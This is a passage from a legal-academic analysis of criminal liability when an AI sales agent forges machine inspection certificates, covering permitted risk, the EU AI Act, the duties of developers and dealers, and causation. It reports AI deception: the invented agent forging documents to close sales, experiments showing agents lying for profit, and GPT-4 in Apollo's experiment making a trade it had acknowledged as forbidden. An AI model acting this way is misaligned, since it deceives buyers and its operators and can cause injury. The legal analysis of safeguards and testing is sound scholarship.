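Permitted risk is risk that the law tolerates because the activity is useful and the people responsible have taken the required precautions. Road traffic is the standard example. Everyone knows that cars will kill people this year, but a driver who follows the rules and still hits someone has not committed an offence. Sachoulidou describes permitted risk as a cap on the duty of care, so the victim and the legal order have to accept whatever danger remains after all precautions. Gleß and Weigend argue that this is fair because the public benefits from the new technology and so should not use criminal law to shift all the unavoidable risk onto its providers. Insurance or strict civil liability could compensate the victims.

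How much risk the law permits depends on how useful the activity is and what it endangers. Gleß and Weigend would allow a well-tested self-driving car onto the road even if it had, in rare cases, stopped suddenly in a situation nobody had planned for. They would permit less risk from a toy, because it is less useful. They also expect people to accept surprises more readily in online shopping than with armed drones, even if shoppers suffer small financial losses. Online shopping is their closest example to the sales agent, but it only partly helps the dealer. Most people would not call €15,000 a small loss, and in the injury variant the harm isn't financial.

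Beck also considers who benefits, how well the people involved can control the system, and whether they have used every available means of reducing the risk. The law should tolerate less risk to bystanders than to people who have knowingly chosen to deal with the system. The injured worker is a bystander. The buyer chose to chat with the agent but did not agree to receive forged documents, so his choice should count for little.

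The permission covers only the danger that remains after the precautions, so it does not extend to a danger that a cheap measure would remove. In Sachoulidou's view, society accepts the resulting responsibility gap only as long as companies closely follow the state of the art, and it should reconsider if the precautions prove unworthy of its trust. With the figures above, the document check saves buyers an average of €37.50 per sale. Under the Hand formula in American law, it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. German courts do not calculate like this, and they would not convert an injury such as a crushed hand into a sum of money. Still, if the check costs a few cents per document, it is hard to see how weighing the interests could favour omitting it.

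The limit can also move over time. Gleß and Weigend expected that once self-driving cars became a normal part of traffic, the people behind them would answer only for avoidable errors in design or programming. They thought search engines had already reached this point by 2014, at least for ordinary risks to privacy. Exaggeration by sales agents may also become an accepted risk, since buyers have always discounted sales talk. Forged inspection certificates seem unlikely to become one, because a certificate is useful only if buyers can take it at face value.

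### Technical standards and the state of the art

German law does not give companies a published standard that protects them from prosecution if they follow it. According to Münster, technical rules such as those of standards bodies are only weak evidence of what care requires. Private organisations have no authority to decide what is criminal, and their rules can fall behind the technology. Following industry practice is not a defence either, because the law demands the necessary care even where the industry usually takes less. The dealer could not defend himself by proving that all his competitors run their agents without a document check.

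Another reason Beck distrusts some private standards is that they can reflect the interests of the companies that wrote them, especially when they are internal guidelines. Sachoulidou has the same concern about the standards that companies will help write under the EU AI Act, though she expects defendants to rely on them as evidence that they acted lawfully.

For dangerous products, courts use a stricter measure, the state of science and technology. This is the established knowledge, at the time of release, that would allow a manufacturer to recognise and avoid a danger. Münster sees a problem when only a few companies work on a technology, because a leading company may then define the state of the art by its own practice. Another scholar, Wigger, believes that the duty to monitor products after sale lets the measure keep up with automated vehicles. Münster agrees for the product's life as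 a whole, but not for its first release, when there is nothing yet to monitor. At that point, a court would have to examine the company's own risk analysis, without treating the market leader's practice as decisive.

With deceptive agents, this difficulty is smaller than it was a few years ago. Several developers and outside organisations now test for deception, so a developer that does not test at all does less than others have shown to be possible. How to prevent deception is less settled, but comparing a certificate with the dealer's own files is already possible without further AI research.

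### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Breaking it does not automatically make someone criminally negligent, but its duties are evidence of the care that lawmakers expect. Four groups of rules bear on deception:

- Manipulation and deception. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's decisions, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers both supplying and using such a system.
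- General-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to give companies that build on them documentation of the model's capabilities and limits. If a model poses a systemic risk, meaning one with large effects across the EU, the developer must also test it, reduce that risk and report serious incidents.
- Transparency. Since August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. They must also mark generated text and images in a machine-readable way, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed more time for systems already on the market.
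- High-risk systems. The Act requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring. In the original text most of these duties begin in August 2026, and the Commission's 2025 proposal would postpone them.

Article 5 comes closest to covering the forged certificate, but the word "purposefully" makes its scope unclear. If it refers to a human purpose, the ban does not cover deception that no human intended. The words "or effect" suggest a wider reading, as does recital 29, under which the provider or deployer need not intend significant harm. On that reading, a lie that serves the agent's own goal could fall under the ban. The text does not settle the matter, so basing a criminal conviction on it would be risky.

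The documentation duty is probably more useful in practice. A developer that knows its model invents documents under sales pressure, but does not tell its customers, can hardly claim to have described the model's limits. The systemic-risk duties were not written for a single deceptive sale, and a buyer who is told that he is talking to a machine still does not know that the certificate is false.

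Selling used machinery is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the high-risk duties do not bind the dealer, whenever they take effect. A court could still draw on them for some idea of what a careful deployer does: follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and stop using it when a danger appears. But it should not apply them in full to a business that lawmakers chose to leave out.

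### What the developer and the deployer each have to do

German criminal law punishes only human beings. Companies can face regulatory fines, but to get a conviction a prosecutor has to identify the individuals who failed in their duties. Ibold (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht*, therefore treats the company's duties separately from those of the individuals within it. "The developer" and "the dealer" here mean the people responsible at each company.

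Gleß and Weigend use one word, *Betreiber* (operator), for everyone from the programmer to the responsible user. This is convenient, but it obscures that these people can prevent different things. It makes more sense to assign each duty to whoever has the knowledge and power to carry it out.

Design, testing and warning fall mainly to the developer, because no one else can change how the model was trained and few others can compare its behaviour across many customers. Gleß and Weigend derive from the case law on dangerous products that a manufacturer must meet the state of science and technology, test before sale and warn users of remaining dangers. For a model that will power sales agents, testing should include situations in which lying would help the model achieve its goal. The warning also has to be specific, because a machine dealer who reads only that "the model may make mistakes" would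 not learn that his agent might forge a safety document.

The deployer's duties concern the agent's task, permissions and supervision. The dealer let his agent create and send documents without anyone looking at them first. He can probably achieve the most by limiting the agent's permissions, because an agent that can only attach certificates already in his files cannot send one it has made up.

Human supervision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Beck objects that a duty to check everything would defeat the purpose of handing work to a machine, and that the human in the loop often has only a symbolic function. Facebook's moderators had three seconds to judge a post, and drivers need an estimated 6 to 26 seconds to take over from a largely self-driving car. A salesperson who watches twenty chats at once has similarly little time to step in, so a dealer who appoints one and takes no other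 precaution has not done enough.

Both companies have to keep watching the agent after its release and stop it if necessary. The leading authority is the BGH's leather spray judgment of 1990. From 1980, a manufacturer received reports that people had trouble breathing after using its spray, some with fluid on the lungs. Its investigations did not identify a harmful ingredient. In May 1981 the managing directors decided to improve the warnings but not recall the product, and more people fell ill. The court held that directors could be criminally liable for failing to order a recall, even though nobody had established which substance was responsible. In a passage quoted by Münster, the court based the breach of duty on a general ban on creating dangers that lead to bodily harm, which applies even where no specific rule forbids the conduct.

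Unlike the court, Gleß and Weigend do not require the original release to have been wrongful. In their view, anyone who lawfully releases an agent that nobody can fully control must keep monitoring it because of that added danger. If the agent behaves harmfully outside very rare situations or cases of gross misuse, the manufacturer must stop selling it and, if necessary, recall it.

Software makes part of this easier, because a developer can update or withdraw a model without collecting anything from customers' homes. Münster suggests that the duty of care may include providing for such updates. But deception is harder to notice, because a buyer with a forged certificate may never find out, whereas the people who used the spray knew that they could not breathe. Complaints may therefore take a long time to arrive, so monitoring has to include checking samples of what the agent sends.

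### How far each company may rely on the other

Under the principle of reliance, a person may normally trust others to meet their duties of care, unless there is reason to doubt that they will. German courts developed the principle for road traffic, where a driver with right of way may assume that others will yield. They later applied it to surgical teams and other work divided among several people, who would otherwise all have to check each other's work.

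The dealer may therefore assume that the developer has tested the model and reported the results honestly. He doesn't have to repeat a laboratory's safety evaluation. But he may not go on trusting the model after his own tests have shown forgeries, whatever the developer's brochure said. The developer may assume that a business customer will follow clear instructions and switch on a check described as necessary. It may no longer assume this if its usage data show that many customers leave the check off. It would then have to warn them again, turn the check on by default, or stop supplying customers who refuse to use it.

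A job can also go undone because each party trusts the other to do it. The dealer may assume that the developer screens documents, while the developer assumes that the dealer does. Neither can rely on the principle of trust unless there was some basis for the belief, such as a contract or a manual that assigned the task. If nothing assigned it, a careful person would have asked who was doing the screening.

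Relying on the agent itself is different, because a machine has no duties of care. Janneke de Snaijer, also writing in the volume edited by Gless and Whalen-Bridge, examines how far surgeons may trust the robots they operate with. She concludes that Swiss law holds surgeons responsible for the robots to an unreasonable degree while also requiring them to use new technology. Her argument is persuasive for a robot that performs limited tasks in an operating theatre, but it hardly helps the dealer, because nobody required him to use a sales agent and he had seen his own agent forge documents.

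### Does the 3% rate exceed permitted risk?

The dealer almost certainly created a risk that the law does not permit. He knew that the agent forged documents, and he did not use an available check that would have prevented most of the forgeries. The forgery rate comes from simulated sales, so the real rate may be higher or lower, and this uncertainty is a reason for more caution. Even if the real rate were 1%, a cheap check would be worth using.

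His position would improve if the check seriously damaged his business, for example by blocking a third of all genuine certificates. A court might then accept that he could reasonably leave it off. But it would still ask why he had not stopped the agent from sending certificates and had an employee send them instead.

Switching on the check would not have made everything lawful either. The remaining 0.5% may be tolerable for delivery estimates, but it is much harder to accept for safety certificates on machines that can maim people, especially when a simple limit on the agent's permissions would bring the rate close to zero. No single percentage is the threshold for permitted risk across all sales agents.

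Whether the developer stayed within permitted risk depends on facts that the invented case leaves open. It probably did if it had tested the model in sales situations, told the dealer what it found and recommended the check, because it could then rely on him to follow the advice. It exceeded permitted risk if it knew of the forgeries and said nothing. The hardest case is a developer that never ran such tests. In early 2023 it might have argued that nobody expected a sales agent to forge documents to close a deal. By 2026 so many experiments had shown agents lying for profit that a developer selling a model for sales work had every reason to test for deception.

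These answers concern only the creation of the risk. Whether the omitted check would have caught this particular certificate is a separate matter.

### Is the standard too vague for criminal law?

Article 103(2) of Germany's constitution allows punishment only if a law defined the act as criminal before the person committed it. Section 229 of the Criminal Code, on negligent bodily harm, provides only that whoever negligently injures another person faces up to three years in prison or a fine. It contains nothing about agents, error rates or document checks. A developer could fairly complain that it cannot tell from this wording how honest its model has to be.

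Münster's analysis gives the complaint some support. Courts speak of "strict" or "highest" demands on manufacturers, which are too vague to guide their conduct. For new products, judges and expert witnesses tend to assess care case by case, and they do so after the accident, when it is easy to believe that anyone could have seen it coming.

The same objection applies to the punishment of negligent doctors and builders, which German law still allows. The Federal Constitutional Court accepts broad terms in criminal statutes if the courts can make them more precise over time. This works well for scaffolding or hospital hygiene, where there are decades of decisions, and less well for AI agents. The objection is therefore strong for a developer that has taken every known precaution and is unsure whether a remaining rate of 0.5% is low enough, but very weak for a dealer who measured a danger and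 did not use an available remedy, since no plausible version of the standard would allow that.

More precise rules would help honest developers. Gleß and Weigend would prefer the legislature or the government to set the limits of permitted risk for each type of agent and area of use, though they admit this would take more work. Hörnle doubts ordinary legislation can keep pace and thinks voluntary standards might work faster, but this brings back the problem of companies writing their own rules. Sachoulidou discusses a new offence of releasing an AI system with unlimited capacity to learn and without sufficient safeguards. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that the release caused a particular injury. She fears the offence could criminalise too much and hold back useful systems. It would also still be vague, because a court would have to decide which safeguards are sufficient.

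## Whether the forbidden risk produced the harm

The dealer almost certainly created an impermissible risk by running the agent without the document check. The worker's injury is attributable to him only if the case also passes the second test, realisation of the risk. His breach may be as irrelevant to the injury as the broken indicator was to the collision.

German textbooks use this test to exclude harm that came about in a way outside ordinary experience, harm that the breached rule was not meant to prevent, and harm that would have happened even with due care. For unintended deception, these exclusions matter mostly in the injury variant, since negligence is not enough for fraud.

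### Harm outside ordinary experience

Hefendehl calls a course of events atypical if it lies completely outside what people ordinarily have to expect, as when a gunshot victim dies because the hospital burns down. The shot caused the death, since the victim would not otherwise have been in the hospital, but the victim died from the fire rather than from the danger posed by the bullet. But a surprising course of events is not always atypical. In a case from the town of Guben, an asylum seeker fleeing from an armed group of skinheads jumped through a closed glass door and died of the cuts. The death was still attributable to the attackers because the jump was an understandable reaction to the threat.

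Leu describes two ways of applying this filter. Roxin asks, after the event, whether the harm was a likely enough consequence of the risk. Leu prefers the jurist M. L. Müller's older idea that the court must name the danger that made the conduct forbidden and then compare it with what happened. For the dealer, the danger is that people will rely on false documents about a machine's condition. A worker caught in a machine with a missing guard is a clear example of that danger. If a crate had fallen on the worker while he was unloading the machine, the certificate would still have caused the injury, because without it the buyer would not have bought the machine. But the injury would not be an example of that danger, because a crate could fall in the same way if the certificate were genuine.

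### How precisely the deception must be foreseeable

Nobody at the dealer's firm could have predicted this particular certificate. A test that required foreseeing such details would always protect the developers and deployers of an inventive agent from liability, but one that required foreseeing only "harm through some lie" would make almost every deception foreseeable.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, take the broad view that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm and not the precise way it comes about. They conclude that an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. They rely partly on *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963. Workmen had left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy was severely burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. The defendant was liable because burns were foreseeable, even though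 the explosion was not. The case concerned compensation, so it does not settle what a German criminal court should require.

Schäfer (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence und Strafrecht*, distinguishes a manufacturer's inability to foresee the particular injury from its inability to foresee how the system would reach its wrong decision. The inability to foresee how the system would reach that decision should matter little. An owner whose dog has bitten before can expect another bite without knowing what goes on in the dog's brain.

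Müller's idea suggests an answer between the two extremes. The ruse must belong to the danger that made the conduct forbidden, even if nobody predicted that particular ruse. Suppose the agent had phoned the buyer and imitated an inspector's voice. The dealer's tests recorded only forged documents, but the call would have created the same false belief that somebody had inspected the machine. A court could therefore reasonably treat it as the same kind of danger. If the agent had instead falsely told the buyer's employer that the buyer took bribes, and the buyer had lost his job, that would be a different danger.

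A broad view of foreseeability widens liability less than one might expect, because the other filters still apply. If the dealer's only wrong was to leave the document check off, the harm from an imitated voice would have happened anyway, because the check does not cover phone calls.

### What the breached rule was meant to prevent

A driver runs a red light, then drives carefully and two crossings later hits a pedestrian who steps into the road without warning. If he had stopped at the light, he would have arrived later and missed her. Hefendehl uses this example to explain the protective-purpose filter. Traffic lights are not meant to keep people away from a certain place at a certain time, so the accident lies outside the rule's purpose.

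A real case about a dentist is closer to the problems of AI developers. A 17-year-old patient had told him there was something wrong with her heart. He gave her a general anaesthetic without first sending her to a hospital for an examination, and she died. The examination would not have found the heart defect, but it would have delayed the anaesthetic, and so her death, by a few days. Hefendehl does not impute the loss of those days to the dentist, because doctors examine patients to find dangers, not to gain time. The same reasoning applies to a developer that skips three months of required safety tests. If the tests would have found nothing, the developer is not responsible for a deception merely because its model would not yet have been on the market when the deception occurred.

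Hefendehl's examples come from traffic and medicine, so for data protection and cybersecurity we have to look at the purposes of the rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects people with regard to the processing of their personal data. If the dealer kept customers' chats for too long, that breach is unrelated to a forged certificate for a machine. It could become relevant if the agent had used the buyer's old chats, which the dealer should have deleted, to work out which lie he would believe. The regulation's recital 75 lists fraud and financial loss among the harms that data processing can lead to, so preventing a lie based on unlawfully kept data plausibly falls within its purpose. The connection is weaker in the injury variant, because the injured worker is not the person whose data the dealer misused.

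Cybersecurity rules mainly serve to keep intruders out. If the dealer protected the agent's account with a weak password but nobody broke in, the agent's own forgery is outside the rule's purpose, even if better security would have prevented it by chance, for instance because a virus scanner would have blocked the attachment. A German court decided a similar case about two people cycling in the dark without lights, one behind the other. The cyclist in front collided with an oncoming one. A light on the rear bicycle might have prevented the collision, but the rule requires cyclists to make themselves visible, not to light up others. By contrast, a security rule that no program may issue documents in the company's name without approval is meant to prevent false documents, whether an intruder or the company's own agent produces them.

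The AI Act's duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine is harder to classify. Recital 132 gives the risk of impersonation or deception as a reason for the duty, and that risk could include more than deception about who is talking. But telling the buyer that the agent was a machine would not have exposed the forged certificate, so a breach of this duty would often fail the third filter instead.

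Leu objects that nobody has worked out a method for finding the purpose of a rule of care, and that authors make plausible claims about purposes without much support. The objection is fair, because a court can describe the purpose of a security rule broadly, as "safe operation of the system", if it wants to convict, or narrowly if it wants to acquit. Laws with published recitals at least give the parties a text to argue about, while internal company guidelines usually do not.

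### The lorry driver and the cyclist

The third filter, lawful alternative conduct, goes back to a 1957 BGH decision (BGHSt 11, 1). A lorry driver overtook a cyclist at about 25 km/h and left 75 centimetres between them, although the rules required at least 1.5 metres. The cyclist, who was very drunk, noticed the lorry late, took fright, pulled sharply to the left and died under the trailer's wheels. According to an expert, the accident would probably have happened in the same way even if the driver had kept the proper distance.

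The court did not hold the driver responsible for the death. Like most German scholars, it treats harm as the result of a breach only if due care would almost certainly have prevented it. Any reasonable doubt about this benefits the accused. Leu notes that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses the same standard.

Roxin has argued since 1962 that this asks for too much. His risk-increase theory requires only that the breach clearly raised the risk compared with lawful conduct. The harm is not imputable if it would certainly have happened anyway, or if it remains doubtful whether the breach raised the risk at all. On this theory, the cyclist's death is imputable to the driver because passing so closely made an accident more likely. One critic, Gerhard Seher, doubts even this, since the cyclist was so drunk that the extra distance may have made no difference.

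As long as the facts are certain, the two theories agree. If due care would certainly have helped, the harm is imputable, and if it would certainly not have helped, it isn't. They disagree about everything in between, and Hefendehl sets out the main objections to Roxin's theory with the replies of its defenders:

- The theory reverses the benefit of the doubt, because it convicts people who may have made no difference. Its defenders reply that the benefit of the doubt concerns facts. Whether the law requires a raised risk or an avoidable harm is a legal question, and once the court has proved a raised risk, no relevant fact is in doubt. They add that a risk cannot be divided into a permitted and a forbidden part, so whoever exceeds the permitted risk creates a risk that is forbidden as a whole.
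- The theory turns harm offences into endangerment offences, which punish people for creating a danger even if nobody gets hurt. Its defenders reply that a person is always responsible for a harm by way of a danger they created. What distinguishes a harm offence is that the danger has led to actual harm, and Roxin's theory still requires this.
- The theory gives courts no way of telling when conduct has measurably raised a risk.

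Leu reports that Roxin also argues on practical grounds that the law must insist on care even where care only improves the chances of a good outcome. A surgeon performing a dangerous operation should not be free to work carelessly just because the patient might have died anyway. Leu accepts this aim but rejects Roxin's conclusion, arguing that lawmakers can enforce rules of care by punishing the breach itself, without treating an injury as the result of a breach that may not have mattered.

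The complaint about measurement is much weaker for an AI agent, because a company can run the agent thousands of times with and without a safeguard. But the claim that the risk is indivisible is also less convincing. Nobody could say how much of the danger to the cyclist came from the missing 75 centimetres, whereas the dealer's tests separate the risk that the check would have removed from the risk that would have remained.

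### The unused check in numbers

By cutting forgeries from 3% of sales to 0.5%, the check would stop 25 of the 30 expected in a thousand sales. If a forged certificate has reached a buyer, the chance that the check would have stopped it is

(3% − 0.5%) / 3% = 5/6 ≈ 83%.

This assumes that the check never provokes a forgery that would not otherwise have happened, and that the court knows nothing more about the certificate.

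Under the courts' standard, an 83% chance that the check would have kept the certificate from reaching the buyer is too low, because the remaining one in six chance is a reasonable doubt. Under Roxin's theory, the injury is attributable to the dealer because leaving the check off made a forgery six times as likely.

Each standard gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose that all 30 forgeries led to injuries. The courts' standard would impute none of the injuries to the dealer, although the check would have prevented 25. Roxin's theory would impute all 30, although 5 would have happened anyway. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. By that measure the courts' standard is better, since it loses only five correct imputations for each wrong one it avoids. Under that standard, however, a court could be practically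 certain that the check would have spared some of the 30 workers and still be unable to convict, because it would have the same doubt about each of them.

Most safeguards for AI agents work only some of the time. If a company leaves out a filter that catches 80% of lies, it will usually be impossible to show with the near-certainty this standard requires that the filter would have prevented a particular injury, so the company's managers will not be held responsible for it. Leu proposes to solve this problem by having lawmakers punish the omission itself, but that works only if they have done so.

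The dealer could also make two weaker arguments. The first is that 97% of his sales involved no forged document. Similarly, a driver whose lorry lost a concrete slab in a bend, killing a pedestrian, could have argued that other lorries had taken the bend at the same speed without an accident. As Hefendehl explains, this argument fails because it shows only that careless conduct sometimes does no harm, not that careful conduct would have done the same harm. The dealer's second argument is that another company's model would have forged the certificate if he had not used this one. But a court does not consider substitute causes that never took effect. A driver who had crashed into an overturned car in a motorway pile-up and injured its owner could not defend himself by saying that the next car would have done the same.

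### Which lawful conduct to compare

The 83% figure depends on comparing what the dealer did with running the same agent with the check on. Leu illustrates how much this choice of comparison matters with a drunk driver who causes an accident. A court could compare him with someone who did not drive, in which case the accident would not have happened, or with a sober driver at the same speed, who might have had the same accident. German courts have instead asked how slowly he would have had to drive to make up for being drunk. Leu considers this absurd, because driving slowly while drunk is also illegal.

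The same mistake is possible with the dealer. If the law does not permit even the remaining forgery rate of 0.5%, switching on the check would not have made his conduct lawful. The right comparison would then be an agent limited to certificates already in his files, rather than one with the check switched on. That limit would almost certainly have prevented the injury, so the dealer would be responsible even under the courts' standard. His best defence is therefore to argue that the law required only the check.

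A developer that never tested its model for deception raises the same question. Schäfer compares insufficient testing with two alternatives, in which the manufacturer either carries out the tests or does not release the system. The link to the harm is easy to show if the developer should not have released the model, but if it should have tested first, a prosecutor has to show that the tests would have found the problem. If a model forges documents in 3% of sales, 200 independent simulated sales have a 99.8% chance of revealing at least one forgery. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 18%. The courts' standard is therefore much easier to meet for frequent deception than for rare deception, even if the rare deception does more damage.

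### Proving the link in an opaque system

A court has to rely on the average of five in six only if it has no better evidence about the individual case. The easiest way to get better evidence is to run the check on the forged certificate itself. If the check compares documents with the dealer's files, it may catch every certificate that the agent invented and miss those it made by altering a genuine one. Once the court knows which kind of forgery it has, the 83% may rise to almost 100% or fall to almost zero, and the two theories would then give the same result.

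Determining whether the forbidden risk produced the harm requires logs of the conversation, the agent's instructions and permissions, the documents it sent, the exact model version and whether the check was on. Such logs can show that the check was off and that no original certificate existed, but not what would have happened with the check on. If the check had blocked the first forgery, the agent might have sent a second one or simply written that the machine had passed its inspection.

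An expert could investigate this by rerunning the conversation. One rerun proves little, but a thousand reruns give a rate. In an ablation test, the expert removes or changes one element at a time and observes how the rate changes. For the certificate in the invented case, the results might look like this:

| Set-up | Runs out of 1,000 in which a forged certificate reaches the buyer |
|---|---|
| As it was on the day | 400 |
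| Without the instruction to raise sales | 300 |
| With the document check on | 2 |
| With only certificates on file available | 0 |

The first figure is far above 3% because this buyer hesitated, and hesitation may make the agent more likely to forge. Turning the check on reduces forgeries by 99.5%, which would probably satisfy even the courts' standard. The instruction to raise sales also contributed, but three quarters of the forgeries would have happened without it, and telling a sales agent to sell more breaks no rule.

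Such tests are limited because the developer may have withdrawn the model, and a simulated buyer may not react like the real one. The company under investigation also often holds the logs. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but this duty does not apply to a machine dealer. If he has kept no logs, he gets the benefit of the doubt, unless the police find the conversation on the buyer's computer. Blycha and colleagues consider existing legal processes inadequate for tracing such evidence, and propose registering agents and tying each one to a legally responsible person. Registration would help show who authorised an agent, but not what a check would have prevented.

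Omissions during training are harder to investigate. Removing bad examples and retraining a large model can be expensive, and the new model may differ from the old one for unrelated reasons. Whether the model's opacity matters depends on which breach the prosecutor alleges. In the leather spray case, the court did not need to know which ingredient made people ill, because the directors' mistake was leaving the whole product on the market. Similarly, a prosecutor does not need to look inside a model to show that withdrawing it would have prevented the harm. But if the alleged mistake is one badly chosen set of training data, showing that the model as a whole caused the harm is not enough.

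Kızılırmak and Ibold both discuss the problem of many hands, which arises because many people contribute to an AI system. This is no obstacle if the developer's filter and the dealer's check would each have stopped the certificate. Each omission then passes the third filter by itself, and neither company can excuse itself by pointing to the other. The case is harder if a safeguard works only when somebody else responds to it. A developer that failed to warn the dealer about forgeries could argue that a warning would have been useless, since the dealer ignored even his own test results. Hefendehl discusses two people who independently put a fatal dose of poison into the same glass, and judges each of them on the assumption that the other obeys the law. If this carries over to warnings, a court would have to ask what a conscientious dealer would have done with the warning, and the developer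 could not rely on the actual dealer's carelessness.

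## When another's free decision breaks the link

A harm can be attributed to someone else even when it comes from the very danger that a company should have prevented. Criminal law treats adults as responsible for their own decisions, so a person who only gave others the opportunity to do harm is not usually responsible for what they did with it. In the invented case, several decisions lie between the dealer's omission and the harm. The agent chose to forge a certificate, an employee may have missed the forgery, and the buyer chose to pay. A court has to decide whether any of these relieves the dealer or the developer of responsibility.

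### From a ban on regress to a rule with exceptions

Under the ban on regress (*Regressverbot*), which Reinhard Frank formulated in his commentary on the German Criminal Code, a person's earlier conduct did not count as a cause of a result that someone else then brought about freely and knowingly. Gleß and Weigend report that most scholars now reject the ban in this general form, because two people can each be independently responsible for the same result.

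A narrower rule has survived. *Übersicht*, a teaching sheet from Freiburg by Kunovic, Schäfer and Wache, illustrates it with a man who carelessly leaves a highly toxic pesticide lying around at home, where his wife takes it and fatally poisons someone. The death is attributed only to her, because she created a new risk that she alone controlled. On the prevailing view, only an intentional act breaks the link. If the second person is careless, both may be liable.

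Kunovic and colleagues add two exceptions in which the first person stays responsible. One applies if that person broke a safety rule meant to protect against misconduct by others. The other applies if the later conduct is so typical of the original danger that it seems part of it, such as an ordinary slip by the surgeon treating a stab wound.

The 2009 school shooting in Winnenden shows how the exception for safety rules works. A 17-year-old killed fifteen people with a pistol that his father had failed to lock away. Gleß and Weigend cite the case to show that someone who leaves a gun unsecured can be guilty of negligent killing if another person foreseeably shoots somebody with it. They ask whether the second person changed the original risk into a different one. If the killer had used the pistol as a club, the death would not be attributed to the owner, because the purpose of locking up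 guns is to prevent shootings.

### Voluntary acts in the common law

English and American lawyers discuss the same problem under the name *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common law court first asks whether the conduct was a cause in fact and then whether it was also the "proximate" cause. Intervening acts are part of the second question.

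The best-known theory of such acts comes from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that courts follow ordinary causal thinking. Suppose a man drops a lit cigarette in a forest and a light breeze fans the smouldering bracken into a fire. He caused the fire. But if the flames are dying down and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it, even though there would have been no flames without the cigarette. For Hart and Honoré, the cause of a harm is not traced back past a voluntary act that aims at it. An act is not fully voluntary if the person is a young child, acts under threat or is mistaken about what they are doing.

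They too recognized duties to guard against other people. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked and a thief walked in. The decorator was liable for the theft, because keeping thieves out was the reason for locking the door.

The two legal traditions usually reach the same result, but Hart and Honoré appeal to how people ordinarily think about causes, whereas the German rule depends on who is legally responsible. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, drew on experimental psychology and found good support for Hart and Honoré's two main principles, that people pick out abnormal events and human choices as causes. Their theory could be less stable for AI, because if people came to see agents as making real choices, common sense might one day treat an agent's forgery, like the pouring of the petrol, as a choice that breaks the link. At present people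 seem to lean the other way, since *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that they blame the human more than the AI even for the same act.

### Does the agent make a free decision?

Nobody at the dealer's firm decided to forge the certificate, and in everyday language the agent did. Just Security calls this "pseudo-agency", because the technology can produce something that its creator neither put in nor intended. Gleß and Weigend admit that an injury caused by a self-driving car looks in some ways like the car's own deed, but they do not think the car's decision relieves the humans of responsibility, because only a being that forms its own will could have this effect. In their view, responsibility requires a conscience, meaning the ability to judge one's own decisions by ethical standards. Others can restrain an agent that lacks one, but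 blaming it makes no more sense than blaming a wild animal or a person with severe delusions.

Gleß and Weigend wrote this in 2014, and the line has since become harder to draw. In Apollo's experiment, GPT-4 wrote that the rules forbade the trade before making it. A model can therefore produce text that looks like a moral judgement of its own conduct. But such text does not show that the model can answer for what it does, and Gleß and Weigend's test requires that ability.

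More recent writers mostly agree with their conclusion. Schäfer finds no good reason to treat AI systems as responsible third parties. Sachoulidou points out that they lack self-awareness and a meaningful purpose of their own, and so lack the capacity for judgement and free will that blame requires. *Operational Agency*, which deals with American law, reaches the same result with an argument based on risk. If a developer builds an AI with a high-risk profile, the AI's unlawful acts are the materialisation of a risk the developer created, so they do not break the chain of liability.

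Writers disagree about what the agent resembles instead. Jakubski, a Polish author who studies crime involving AI agents, regards the agents as adaptive tools, not a new kind of perpetrator. Navarro-Dolmestch (2025), in *Sobre una adecuación del derecho penal ante los conflictos*, cites the legal scholar Mark Dsouza's view that an unpredictable tool is still a tool. The tool view works well for people who deliberately use an agent to commit a crime, which is the situation Dsouza has in mind, but less well for the dealer, because he did not use his agent to forge anything.

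An animal can do harm without an order, and its keeper may be liable for failing to restrain it, but an animal cannot invent an inspection certificate, as a child could. German law treats children under 14 as incapable of guilt even if they know what they are doing, so a ten-year-old who forges a school report acts intentionally but not culpably. This makes a child the closest comparison to an agent that lies to reach a goal. The comparison also avoids making the dealer responsible for everything the agent does, since parents are responsible only for their own failures of supervision. For the intervening act, however, the choice of comparison does not matter, because no hammer, dog or ten-year-old can take over responsibility from the adult in charge.

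### The argument from autonomy

The opposing view starts from control, which Kızılırmak places "at the heart of liability". A company that leaves decisions to a machine gives up some of that control. Ignacio Benítez, quoted by Navarro-Dolmestch, warns that if the machine makes its own decisions, they may break the causal link between the damage and the producer, distributor or user.

Navarro-Dolmestch distinguishes between levels of autonomy. At low levels, the machine's act is still connected to what its developer, trainer, distributor or user did. At high levels, there is supposedly no causal connection to a human, not even a hypothetical one, so only the machine has acted. One example is a trading algorithm that learns to move the price by placing huge orders and then withdrawing them.

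This goes too far as a claim about causation. The algorithm would not have traded if nobody had built it and connected it to a market, which is enough to satisfy the but-for test. Navarro-Dolmestch also holds that a designer or programmer always sets the machine's purpose, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no link to a human remains. We may lack an explanation of why the algorithm chose this method, but causation does not depend on one, as the leather spray case showed.

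The argument is stronger as a claim about fairness, because people should not have to answer for choices they neither made nor could have foreseen. But the test of impermissible risk already protects those who took every reasonable precaution. If autonomy were a further defence, companies could reduce their liability by giving their agents more freedom and watching them less.

*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a more limited version for American tort law, which deals with civil compensation. Employers are traditionally not liable for what an employee does on a "frolic" of his own. The paper describes a "computational frolic" as an agent drifting from the user's goals without the user intending or noticing it. In one example, an agent moves into content about self-harm that the user never asked for. The user would not be liable, but the developer would be strictly liable for a design defect,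 because the system did not make the agent check its course against the user's goals.

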